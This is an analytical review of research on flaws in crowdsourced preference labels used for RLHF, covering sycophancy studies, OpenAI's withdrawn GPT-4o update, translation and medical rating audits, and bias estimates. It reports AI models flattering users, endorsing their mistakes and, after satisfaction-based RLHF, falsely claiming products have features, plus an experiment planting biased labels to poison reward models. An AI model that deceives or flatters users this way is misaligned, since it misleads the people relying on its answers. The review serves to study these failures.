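Suppose answers with the feature all score higher than answers without it by the same amount, the gap. As in the calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, ideal training then multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the gap and λ are both 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. A feature in 30% of answers would then appear in 54%, but one in 1% would appear in only 2.7%. With a gap of −0.1, the same training would reduce the feature from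 30% to 14%. Training therefore enlarges a bias most when the reward favors the feature and the starting model already produces it fairly often.

In practice, answers with the same feature get different scores, so knowing that most labels are biased isn't enough to predict the effect of training. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices exactly would still score agreement about 0.09 lower on average, because the large loss to the outstanding correction outweighs the small wins over the others. Light training on that reward would make the model agree less often. To predict this, an auditor would need to know how strongly raters prefer each answer, which a single vote per pair doesn't show.

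To see how often rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which a user suggests something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others.

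That result follows largely from the selection rule, since choosing by a reward that favors agreement will usually produce more agreement. A more informative result is that, over the full set of questions, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before. But this part of the study doesn't trace the reward models' preference for agreement back to the raters' labels, so the preference could have come from somewhere else.

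*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a more direct experiment on the labels. The researchers planted a bias in preference data, trained reward models on it, and used the reward models to train models that didn't already have the bias. The bias grew, even when only 3% or 5% of the pairs carried it and the rest came unchanged from HH-RLHF.

This is good evidence that a small share of biased labels can visibly affect a trained model. It is a weaker guide to the effect of ordinary labels, mainly because the biased answer was chosen over an unbiased one in every planted pair. Human leanings are usually less consistent. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, for example, expressions of doubt were almost as common in chosen texts as in rejected ones, which means that many pairs favored the text expressing doubt.

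*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had it, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way. Another language model classified the assistant's replies to the customer. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

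| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The customers could see only the price, so a false claim could please them until the product arrived. Liang and colleagues found that the models' internal estimates of the truth changed much less than their claims. The large effect illustrates the risk of collecting ratings before people can know whether an answer was good. It is less useful for estimating the effect of ordinary preference training, because the models were explicitly rewarded for immediate satisfaction and the customers could not check their claims. The feedback also appears to have come at least partly from a language model, since *RLHS* (2025), which introduced these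 models, includes a separate study of how well AI feedback matched human feedback.

*RLHS* also trained models on feedback given after simulated users had seen the outcome of their choice. In tests outside the shopping task, these models did better than both the starting model and the one trained on immediate satisfaction.

Other comparisons show that further training doesn't always enlarge a bias. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same underlying model but updated training. The newer version agreed with users' mistakes about a tenth as often. However, Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, agreed with them 3.6 times as often as Mistral 7B did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because developers change many things between versions.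 Hosking and colleagues' comparison of how assertive Llama 2 and Command sounded has the same limitation.

To measure how much training enlarges a natural bias, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one with the crowd's labels and the other with experts' corrections. Both copies and both reward models would need the full text of every question. People who didn't know which copy had written an answer would then check answers from both copies and the starting model. MultiPref already has both kinds of label and could supply the training data, but its experts disagree so often that several would have to judge each pair again.

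## Answers that agree with the user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues modeled a form of sycophancy in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe. A chatbot can learn this from preference labels if raters systematically favor answers that agree with the user, even when a correction would be better.

Much of the research tests what models write rather than how people judge it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized the field for not evaluating human perception. It also matters who does the rating, because a user who holds the mistaken belief may enjoy having it confirmed. A rater who only reads the conversation has less to gain from agreement but may still miss the mistake.

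### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested raters who only read the conversation. The team, mostly at Anthropic, collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet claims. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which one of the researchers checked using GPT-4 and a web search.

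In each conversation, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One user thought the sun looks yellow from space. The false answer agreed and claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white in photographs. The truthful answer explained that the sun looks yellow from Earth only because of the atmosphere.

Five crowd raters judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 choices. They were told little more than to pick the better answer and were not allowed to check facts elsewhere.

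The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that a probability density can never exceed one.

Raters usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as difficulty rose. At the hardest level, the average rater chose the false answer in over 35% of cases. The paper charts the shares for the other levels but doesn't give the exact values.

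Each level has about 33 misconceptions and 166 choices. The margin of error for a share of 35% is therefore about 7 percentage points if all the choices are independent, and about 16 if the five raters of a pair always agree. The actual margin is probably between the two, so small differences between neighboring levels could easily be due to chance.

The levels are also less distinct than they sound. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly the first six levels differ only by fractions of a percentage point. Sharma and colleagues describe the measure as imperfect, but note that human choices got worse as the measure rose.

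The reference judgement is weakest at the hardest level. The misconceptions there include the claims that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss and that the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing. A rater could reasonably defend either claim, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. Such statements are more likely to be at the hardest level because Claude 2 would tend to give them a higher probability. If a tenth of the statements there were true or debatable, and raters endorsed those 70% of the time, an endorsement rate of 35% for the whole level would mean a rate of about 31% for the real misconceptions.

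### Persuasion or agreement

The share of false choices does not apply to ordinary chatbot answers, which are sometimes truthful and, when false, have not been picked from thousands of attempts. The researchers deliberately made a hard test of whether raters could resist the kind of answer that a very capable but sycophantic model might give. They told a model to deceive people subtly and convincingly, generated 4,096 false answers per misconception, and kept the one that a preference model (their term for a reward model) scored highest. They describe no such selection for the truthful answers.

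The experiment also cannot show how much the raters cared about agreement. Every false answer agreed with the user and every truthful answer disagreed, so a rater who found the false argument convincing made the same choice as one who wanted the user to feel supported. Raters could have produced the result just by failing to recognize the truth. If they recognized it in 30% of cases at the hardest level and guessed in the other 70%, they would choose the false answer 35% of the time without favoring agreement.

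Combining the raters' choices gave better results than relying on one rater, which suggests that some of the errors were random. If each of five raters had an independent 35% chance of choosing the false answer, a majority of them would choose it about 24% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if nearly all raters shared some misconceptions.

Researchers could isolate the effect of agreement by keeping both answers the same and changing only what the user says. Some raters would see a user who states the misconception, and others would see a user who asks neutrally whether it is true. If 35% chose the false answer in the first case and 30% in the second, agreement would account for 5 percentage points, and the rest would come from the answers themselves.

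The preference model used to train Claude 2 did somewhat worse than the raters at the hardest level, where it favored the false answer 45% of the time. In 95% of cases, it also favored false answers over bare corrections such as "I don't think that's right." That figure is weak evidence that the model favors agreement, because a reader may also prefer a detailed paragraph to a single unexplained sentence.

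### Agreement in existing labels

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference for agreement in labels that Anthropic had already collected. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. For each feature, GPT-4 said which answer had more of it or that they were about equal. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, calculating the gap between two answers from these features alone:

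gap = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₂₃x₂₃

Here x is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The feature's coefficient is c. The method correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same collection (72%).

In the main analysis, matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred more than any other feature, from 50% to about 56% when everything else was equal. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, but ranked fifth, after an authoritative tone, empathy and relevance to the question. The paper shows the effect of truthfulness in a chart but doesn't give a number. When the researchers changed which pairs or features they included, matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top but did not always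 come first.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often raters would choose a false answer that agrees with the user over a truthful one that doesn't. A 56% chance corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. If truthfulness has a positive but smaller coefficient, and the effects add, raters would choose the false answer between 50% and 56% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal, which is at most a slight preference for agreement over truth.

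There are three reasons to think that even this slight lean may be overstated:

- The figure for matching beliefs combines two features, agreement with what the user stated and agreement with what the user implied. The researchers added them because their separate effects were unreliable. If each contributed half, an answer that had only one of them would win 53% of the time.

- GPT-4 could see from the conversation whether an answer agreed with the user, but often needed outside knowledge to tell whether it was true. Mistakes in the truthfulness comparisons would make truthfulness look less important than it was. The researchers checked GPT-4's comparisons by hand and were satisfied with them, but don't report an error rate for each feature.

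- The questions put to GPT-4 asked about the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. An answer that gives a vegetarian a recipe without meat matches a stated preference, and a rater should reward it for that.

The regression is therefore decent evidence that agreement with the user predicts approval in ordinary labels, but not that raters chose false answers, knowingly or not, because those answers agreed with the user. The researchers conclude only that human judgement contributes to sycophancy, since their model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

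### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings count here as crowdsourced preference labels, with the users as raters. In an early assessment, OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It does not separate the effects of the changes.

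Before OpenAI launched the update, the company's standard test sets gave generally good results, and the small group of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

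The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

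Experts and users did disagree in this case, and the company later sided with the experts, but the case can't be used to estimate how often users' labels are wrong. OpenAI does not report how many users preferred the new version, by what margin, or how many testers objected. The testers gave an overall impression of the model and did not re-judge the answers that users had rated, so no agreement rate can be calculated. The case also became known because the launch went badly. Judging how far to trust such misgivings would require knowing how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

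OpenAI could have measured the users' errors with a blind expert audit of rated answers from the old and new versions. If users rated the new version higher mainly where it endorsed something the experts considered wrong, that would have been direct evidence of bias in the labels.

### Ratings of agreeable and accurate chatbots

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' ratings with a measure of accuracy independent of those users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version was told to be supportive and criticize only gently, and the hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even if that meant contradicting the facts. The baseline had no such instructions.

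To measure accuracy, the researchers asked each version of the chatbot questions from TruthfulQA and then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They also tested general knowledge without any pressure. Separately, 200 people recruited through Prolific each discussed three political proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one randomly assigned version and rated it on five-point scales.

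| Version | Correct without pressure | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so each should be compared only across versions, not with the other column. All four versions were about equally accurate without pressure. This means the instructions changed how readily the model gave way under pressure, not its knowledge.

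Users rated the most accurate version lowest on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. They rated the hard-sycophantic version about the same as the baseline, although it was correct after pressure only about a seventh as often. With around 50 people per version, the study could have missed a quarter-point difference between those two. But if ratings followed accuracy closely, such a large drop in accuracy should have lowered the ratings noticeably.

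Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The political proposals have no correct answer, so users never had to choose between a true reply and a false one, and most probably couldn't tell how easily their chatbot would abandon a fact. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so users may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. In that case, a lower score for respect would be fair. The study is good evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy under pressure, but weaker evidence that users reward falsehoods.

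Other experiments help to separate liking a chatbot from judging its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. They may therefore have accurately reported which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to. Their choices would be faulty labels only if a developer used them to measure the quality of the advice.

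In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. According to the 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined conflicts and in live conversations. The researchers also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Those human judgements are independent of the user, but they are a crowd's opinions about right and wrong, not a fact-check.

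Computer code offers a firmer standard. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners used chatbots to help fix faulty machine learning programs. Those with a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did poorly, yet most users said they had not noticed the signs of sycophancy. If these users had been supplying preference labels, they could hardly have penalized sycophancy they did not notice.

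## Lay ratings re-judged by translators and doctors

Lay raters may miss faults when a judgement depends on training they lack. Translation and medicine are good fields for testing this because both have recognized specialists. Researchers in each have compared lay ratings with professionals' verdicts. They collected the ratings to rank translation systems or to study trust, not as preference labels for training a model. The studies can therefore show what lay raters overlook, but not what a reward model would learn from their ratings.

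### Marking the errors in a translation

In 2018, a team claimed that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeats that evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people without translation qualifications. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd evaluation used older systems, so their findings might not apply to better ones.

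*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger audit, which set a precedent for later re-checks of crowd ratings. The team, at Google, used news translations from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They covered 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each one or more sentences long. For each language pair, the team compared ten translations. Human translators had written three of the German ones and two of the English ones.

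Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, with three working on each segment. They saw the whole document but not the name of the system. They highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Major: could mislead the reader or is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Minor: noticeable, but the meaning survives | 1 |
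| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled to separate the errors | 25 |

A perfect segment scores 0, and errors add points. Suppose a translation renders a river bank as a financial bank, contains one clumsy phrase and uses the wrong quotation marks. A translator who marks all three problems gives it 6.1 points. If a second translator overlooks the quotation marks and a third marks only the mistranslated bank, they give it 6 and 5. The segment's score is the average of the three, 5.7.

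The researchers chose a weight of 5 for major errors after trying values from 1 to 10 on their data. The choice matters little, because counting only major errors produces almost the same ranking of systems.

### Crowd and professional scores on one scale

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). This is the cleanest comparison because both groups used the same scale. The table shows the average of their published scores for each type of translation and also lists the penalty points from the error marking.

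| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, by people | 5.26 | 5.03 | 0.83 |
| Into German, by people told to paraphrase freely | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Into German, by machines | 5.00 | 3.68 | 2.41 |
| From Chinese, by people | 5.06 | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| From Chinese, by machines | 5.01 | 3.98 | 5.33 |

The professionals scored ordinary human translations into German 1.35 points above machine translations, while the crowd put them only a quarter of a point apart. For Chinese, the gap was 0.34 points among professionals and 0.05 among the crowd. The crowd scored German translations higher than the professionals did, by 1.3 points for machine translations and 0.2 points for ordinary human ones.

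The crowd raters seem to have missed errors. Most of the machines' penalty points came from mistranslations, which a native German speaker won't necessarily notice when the German is fluent. But careless rating could also narrow the gap. If about four-fifths of the crowd's scores had nothing to do with the text, a true gap of 1.35 points would shrink to a quarter of a point.

The effect on the ranking varied more. The next table shows how many pairs of systems each set of ratings ordered the same way as the error marking, counting the human translations as systems.

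| Ratings | Into German | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| New crowd scores | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professional scores | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The crowd's ranking for German was good, even though its scores were close together. Its ranking for Chinese was poor. It put a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh, while the error marking put both human translations far ahead. Only 0.08 points separated first place from seventh, so a different group of raters could have changed many of these positions.

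Freitag and colleagues' abstract describes the original WMT ratings as crowd work, but only the Chinese ones were. Researchers and translators had rated the German translations, and their ranking was further from the error marking than the crowd's was. This is probably partly because WMT had fewer than one usable rating for every two German segments and rated different documents for different systems. Another weakness of the original Chinese ratings was that the raters compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese text. They ranked the only human translation last among the nine they rated.

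The best evidence that crowd workers lean in one direction, against free translation, is weak. It comes from a freely paraphrased German translation that placed third in the error marking but tenth and last in the WMT ratings. The study's researchers conclude that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to check. But those WMT ratings came from researchers and translators. Crowd workers ranked the translation fifth, within 0.07 points of third place.

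### Later comparisons of translators and other raters

Translation researchers still disagree about how much training a rater needs. *IndicMT Eval* (2022) first used native speakers as crowd raters to mark errors in translations into Indian languages, but their marks remained inconsistent even after they discussed their disagreements. Language experts with translation experience were more consistent.

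*Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that a simpler procedure matches the quality of full error marking without highly trained annotators. It also found that the official WMT annotators had marked seven times as many errors per segment as the annotators the researchers hired to repeat the work under the same scheme. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the annotators, so a low error count may reflect a lenient annotator rather than a good translation.

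Professionals may also find more errors because they take longer. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), expert translators spent a median of 14 minutes on a segment, compared with 5 minutes for assessors who had good English but weren't required to have translation training. If an audit gives professionals both more time and more difficult instructions, its results can't show that expertise explains the whole gap.

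Better machine translation has made judging quality harder for professionals too. In a preliminary study for *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), experts could not agree on whether GPT-4 or a person had produced the better translation.

Lay readers sometimes notice what a human translator adds. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared published translations of 15 recent novels with a language model's translations. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, but they significantly preferred the human version when they read closely. They also often preferred the version they believed to be human. If their guesses were close to chance, that belief would have helped both versions about equally, so it can't easily explain their preference for the human version. Readers can judge English prose without knowing Polish or Japanese, but they need the original to detect most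 mistranslations.

### Medical answers sorted by doctors

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people rate accurate medical answers higher than inaccurate ones. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, answer the same questions.

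Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" worth 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. Answers with a total of at least 10 counted as high accuracy, and the remaining 44% as low. The low group includes answers that no physician had called wrong, such as those with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes".

The researchers then selected 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited about 100 people for each of three experiments, and each person saw ten randomly chosen answers from the 90. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source.

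| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source guessed correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People could not tell doctors from AI, and they could barely tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. If every low-accuracy answer was wrong, they missed 87% of them. With equal numbers of answers from the two AI groups, they would have been right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, with a kappa of 0.08.

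The higher ratings for AI than for doctors are weaker evidence that lay judgement is faulty. The researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, and some were terse and full of typing errors. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that the doctors had written them voluntarily for a forum and may not have been trying to give their best answers. People also found the AI answers easier to understand, which is a reasonable basis for rating them higher. The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in word count, so length doesn't explain the preference.

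One question was whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 answered that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its answer sounds cautious and sensible, so a reader checking for overconfidence would have no reason to reject it.

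One weakness of the physicians' verdicts is that the four who sorted the answers knew an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to judge answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, and these physicians rated the two about equally for accuracy. Three of the original physicians, who did know the source, rated the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors'. The comparison involves different people, but it suggests that prejudice against AI may have led the original physicians to put some accurate answers in the low-accuracy group. If a third of that group was accurate, and lay raters judged those answers valid 95% of the time, they would still have judged 83% of the rest valid.

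In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI, regardless of their actual source. The label "doctor" raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Most other ratings hardly changed.

The exact rates probably don't apply to preference labels for current chatbots, because GPT-3 is several generations old and the participants only imagined being the patient. They also rated one answer at a time, whereas a rater comparing two answers may notice a contradiction between them and look more closely. But both the medical ratings and the translation scores show that a rater can read a text attentively, understand it and still miss the fault that matters to a specialist.

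### When experts value different things

Replacing lay raters with specialists works best if the specialists agree on what makes an answer good. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) found in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* that they often don't. The researchers hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. These experts compared pairs of answers to 140 Reddit questions and explained each choice in a paragraph, taking 15 to 30 minutes per question. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a person and the other from GPT-3. People wrote both answers in the other 65.

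Two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time, within the range for experts who re-judged Chatbot Arena battles. Kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The accuracy formula used for the Arena audits would put each expert's accuracy at 89%, but it assumes that every pair has one better answer. Xu and colleagues reject that assumption for their material and insist that disagreement does not mean an expert has failed.

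One question was about how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to waves colliding in the ocean. A physics expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves up and down as the wave travels), whereas sound waves are longitudinal. Another physics expert preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both had a good reason, and a developer who used either verdict as the reference would mark wrong any rater who agreed with the other expert.

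The researchers also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowd raters in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd raters 20 times. Experts cited completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowd raters 6 times, while crowd raters were more likely to cite conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and both cited it equally often.

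The difference in accuracy comments may be partly due to the forms. The experts' form asked them to point out factual errors and missing aspects, and their explanations averaged 174 words. The crowd raters could skip the explanation, and those who wrote one averaged 46 words. The two groups also judged different questions.

The experts chose the longer answer in 68% of comparisons, while the WebGPT raters did so in 52% to 57%, depending on the type of pair. The expert figure is based on 129 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 8 points. The experts may have preferred longer answers because those answers were more complete, or they may have shared the taste for length that auditors suspect in crowd votes. A preference for longer answers is therefore not enough by itself to show that a rater lacks expertise.

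The experts agreed only moderately with the public. Across 65 pairs of human-written answers, they preferred the answer with more Reddit votes 62.4% of the time. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and Reddit votes are a rough measure of quality, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators judge qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately instead of asking for a single overall verdict. They cite the error marking by Freitag's team as a possible model. Experts who mark errors have to state their reasons, but they still differ. On the Chinese translations, the strictest translator gave 79% more penalty points on average than the most lenient one. One of the German translators often marked awkward style, and another hardly ever did.

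These differences matter less when researchers average over many texts. The two groups of professionals in the translation audit ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for single segments correlated at only about 0.5. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that experts' overall preferences between long research answers are useful for comparing systems but not for judging individual answers.

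Freitag and colleagues estimated that, with one translator marking each segment, it would take 951 segments per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to put about 95% of system pairs in the same order as the full data. A developer who corrects individual training labels can't rely on averaging over many segments, and would have to tell the experts whether a correct but difficult explanation should beat a simpler one that is slightly wrong.

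## How large and how consistent the biases are

Published error figures for crowd labels range from about 3% to more than 90%. Much of that spread arises because auditors counted different things, so the table groups the results by type of figure. The last column gives the most likely kind of error, which in several cases is only an informed guess.

| Audit | Who labeled | What they judged | Reference judgement | Sample | Size of the error | Likely kind |
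|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miss rates* | | | | | | |
| Hosking and colleagues | Paid crowd | Factual errors in single answers | The authors' own check | About 60 answers per tone | At least 43% missed in cautious answers, 79% in ordinary ones, 91% in assertive ones | Insensitivity, plus bias by tone |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | Coding answers | Expert review | 56 pairs | 39% missed | Mostly insensitivity |
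| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | 35 readers, 10 student programmers | Single answers and programs | Known answers, tests | About 100 wrong outputs per setup | 41% to 47% missed in reading, 30% in programs | Insensitivity |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 lay people | Medical answers | Four physicians | 30 low-accuracy answers | Up to 87% missed | Insensitivity |
| *Conflicts with the reference* | | | | | | |
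| Chiang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena visitors | Pairs of answers | Two graduate students | 320 battles | 25% and 22%, against 10% and 21% between the experts | Mostly noise; bias untested |
| Chou and colleagues | Chatbot Arena visitors | Pairs of answers about images | PhD students | 100 battles | 28%, against 23% between the experts | Mostly noise |
| Surge AI | Chatbot Arena visitors | Pairs of answers | Unnamed reviewers | 500 votes | 52% | Unclear |
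| *Whose Gold?* | Crowdworkers | Pairs of answers | Experts with graduate degrees | 2,885 pairs | 9% opposite winners | Noise alone could explain it |
| Sharma and colleagues | Paid crowd | A truthful and a false answer | Known misconceptions | 266 pairs | Over 35% false choices at the hardest level | Insensitivity or bias |
| Liu and colleagues | 18 developers | Pairs of programs | Tests, code analyser | 660 pairs for correctness, 207 for security | 6% wrong on correctness; 3% wrong and 74% undecided on security | Insensitivity on security |
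| Wang and colleagues | Two annotators | Whether programs run | Simulated web requests | 100 programs | 45% | Shared bias towards code that looks complete |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors | Answers scored "flawless" | Contractors with CriticGPT | Not published | 24% of flagged answers | Unclear |
| *Coefficients and other associations* | | | | | | |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Search Arena visitors | Pairs of answers with citations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 800 votes | 0.29 for supporting citations, 0.27 for irrelevant ones | Insensitivity, perhaps with bias |
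| *SciArena* | Researchers | Pairs of answers with citations | o4-mini | 3,000 votes | 0.16 for supporting citations, −0.15 for bad ones | No bias towards bad citations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Pairs of answers | GPT-4's comparison of features | 15,000 pairs | Agreeing answers win about 56% instead of 50% | Small bias |
| Freitag and colleagues | Paid crowd | German translations | Professional translators | 1,418 segments | Human translations 0.25 points ahead of machines, against 1.35 for professionals | Insensitivity, perhaps with noise |
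| Arena | Chatbot Arena visitors | Pairs of answers | Automated fact-checkers | About 170,000 battles | Weak correlation between models' popularity and accuracy | Unclear |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because an auditor could accurately report very different numbers for the same rater depending on the measure. For example, a rater might miss 40% of wrong answers, never mistake a right one for wrong, and guess when both answers in a pair look right. If 20% of answers are wrong, 32% of random pairs contain exactly one wrong answer. The rater spots the error in 60% of those pairs and guesses in the other 40%, so they choose the wrong answer in 20% of them, or 6.4% of all pairs. The Bradley-Terry coefficient for correctness would be log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

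### Which answers gain

No feature appealed to raters in every audit. Hedging comes closest to a consistent result. Hedged answers scored worst with Hosking and colleagues' raters. In the preference data of Zhou and colleagues, they lost slightly more often than plain answers, but emphatically certain answers also lost to plain ones by about the same margin. Raters in PRISM marked down firm opinions on subjects such as abortion. Raters seem to penalize doubt, but this depends on the subject.

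Longer answers did better on all four public voting sites with a published coefficient for length, although the effect on SciArena was about half that on Search Arena. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar estimate, in which a language model told to prefer the longer answer matched 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% from PRISM. Some of those longer answers were surely better, so the bias is probably smaller than the 7 points above the 50% expected by chance.

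There is also evidence that people do not generally prefer longer responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, human choices had a slightly negative average correlation with a set of surface features that included length. In tests that isolated one feature at a time, the choices of trained preference models differed from the majority human choice 39.4% of the time.

Extra citations helped answers win votes on Search Arena but had almost no effect on SciArena, where both models drew on the same papers. Agreeing with the user helped in each study that measured approval, but not on every question. For example, it didn't help on the question of which chatbot gave the most useful advice.

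Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. In Sharma and colleagues' study, people who had not written the questions judged the 266 pairs, so the results may understate how much a user with a mistaken belief would favor an answer that confirmed it.

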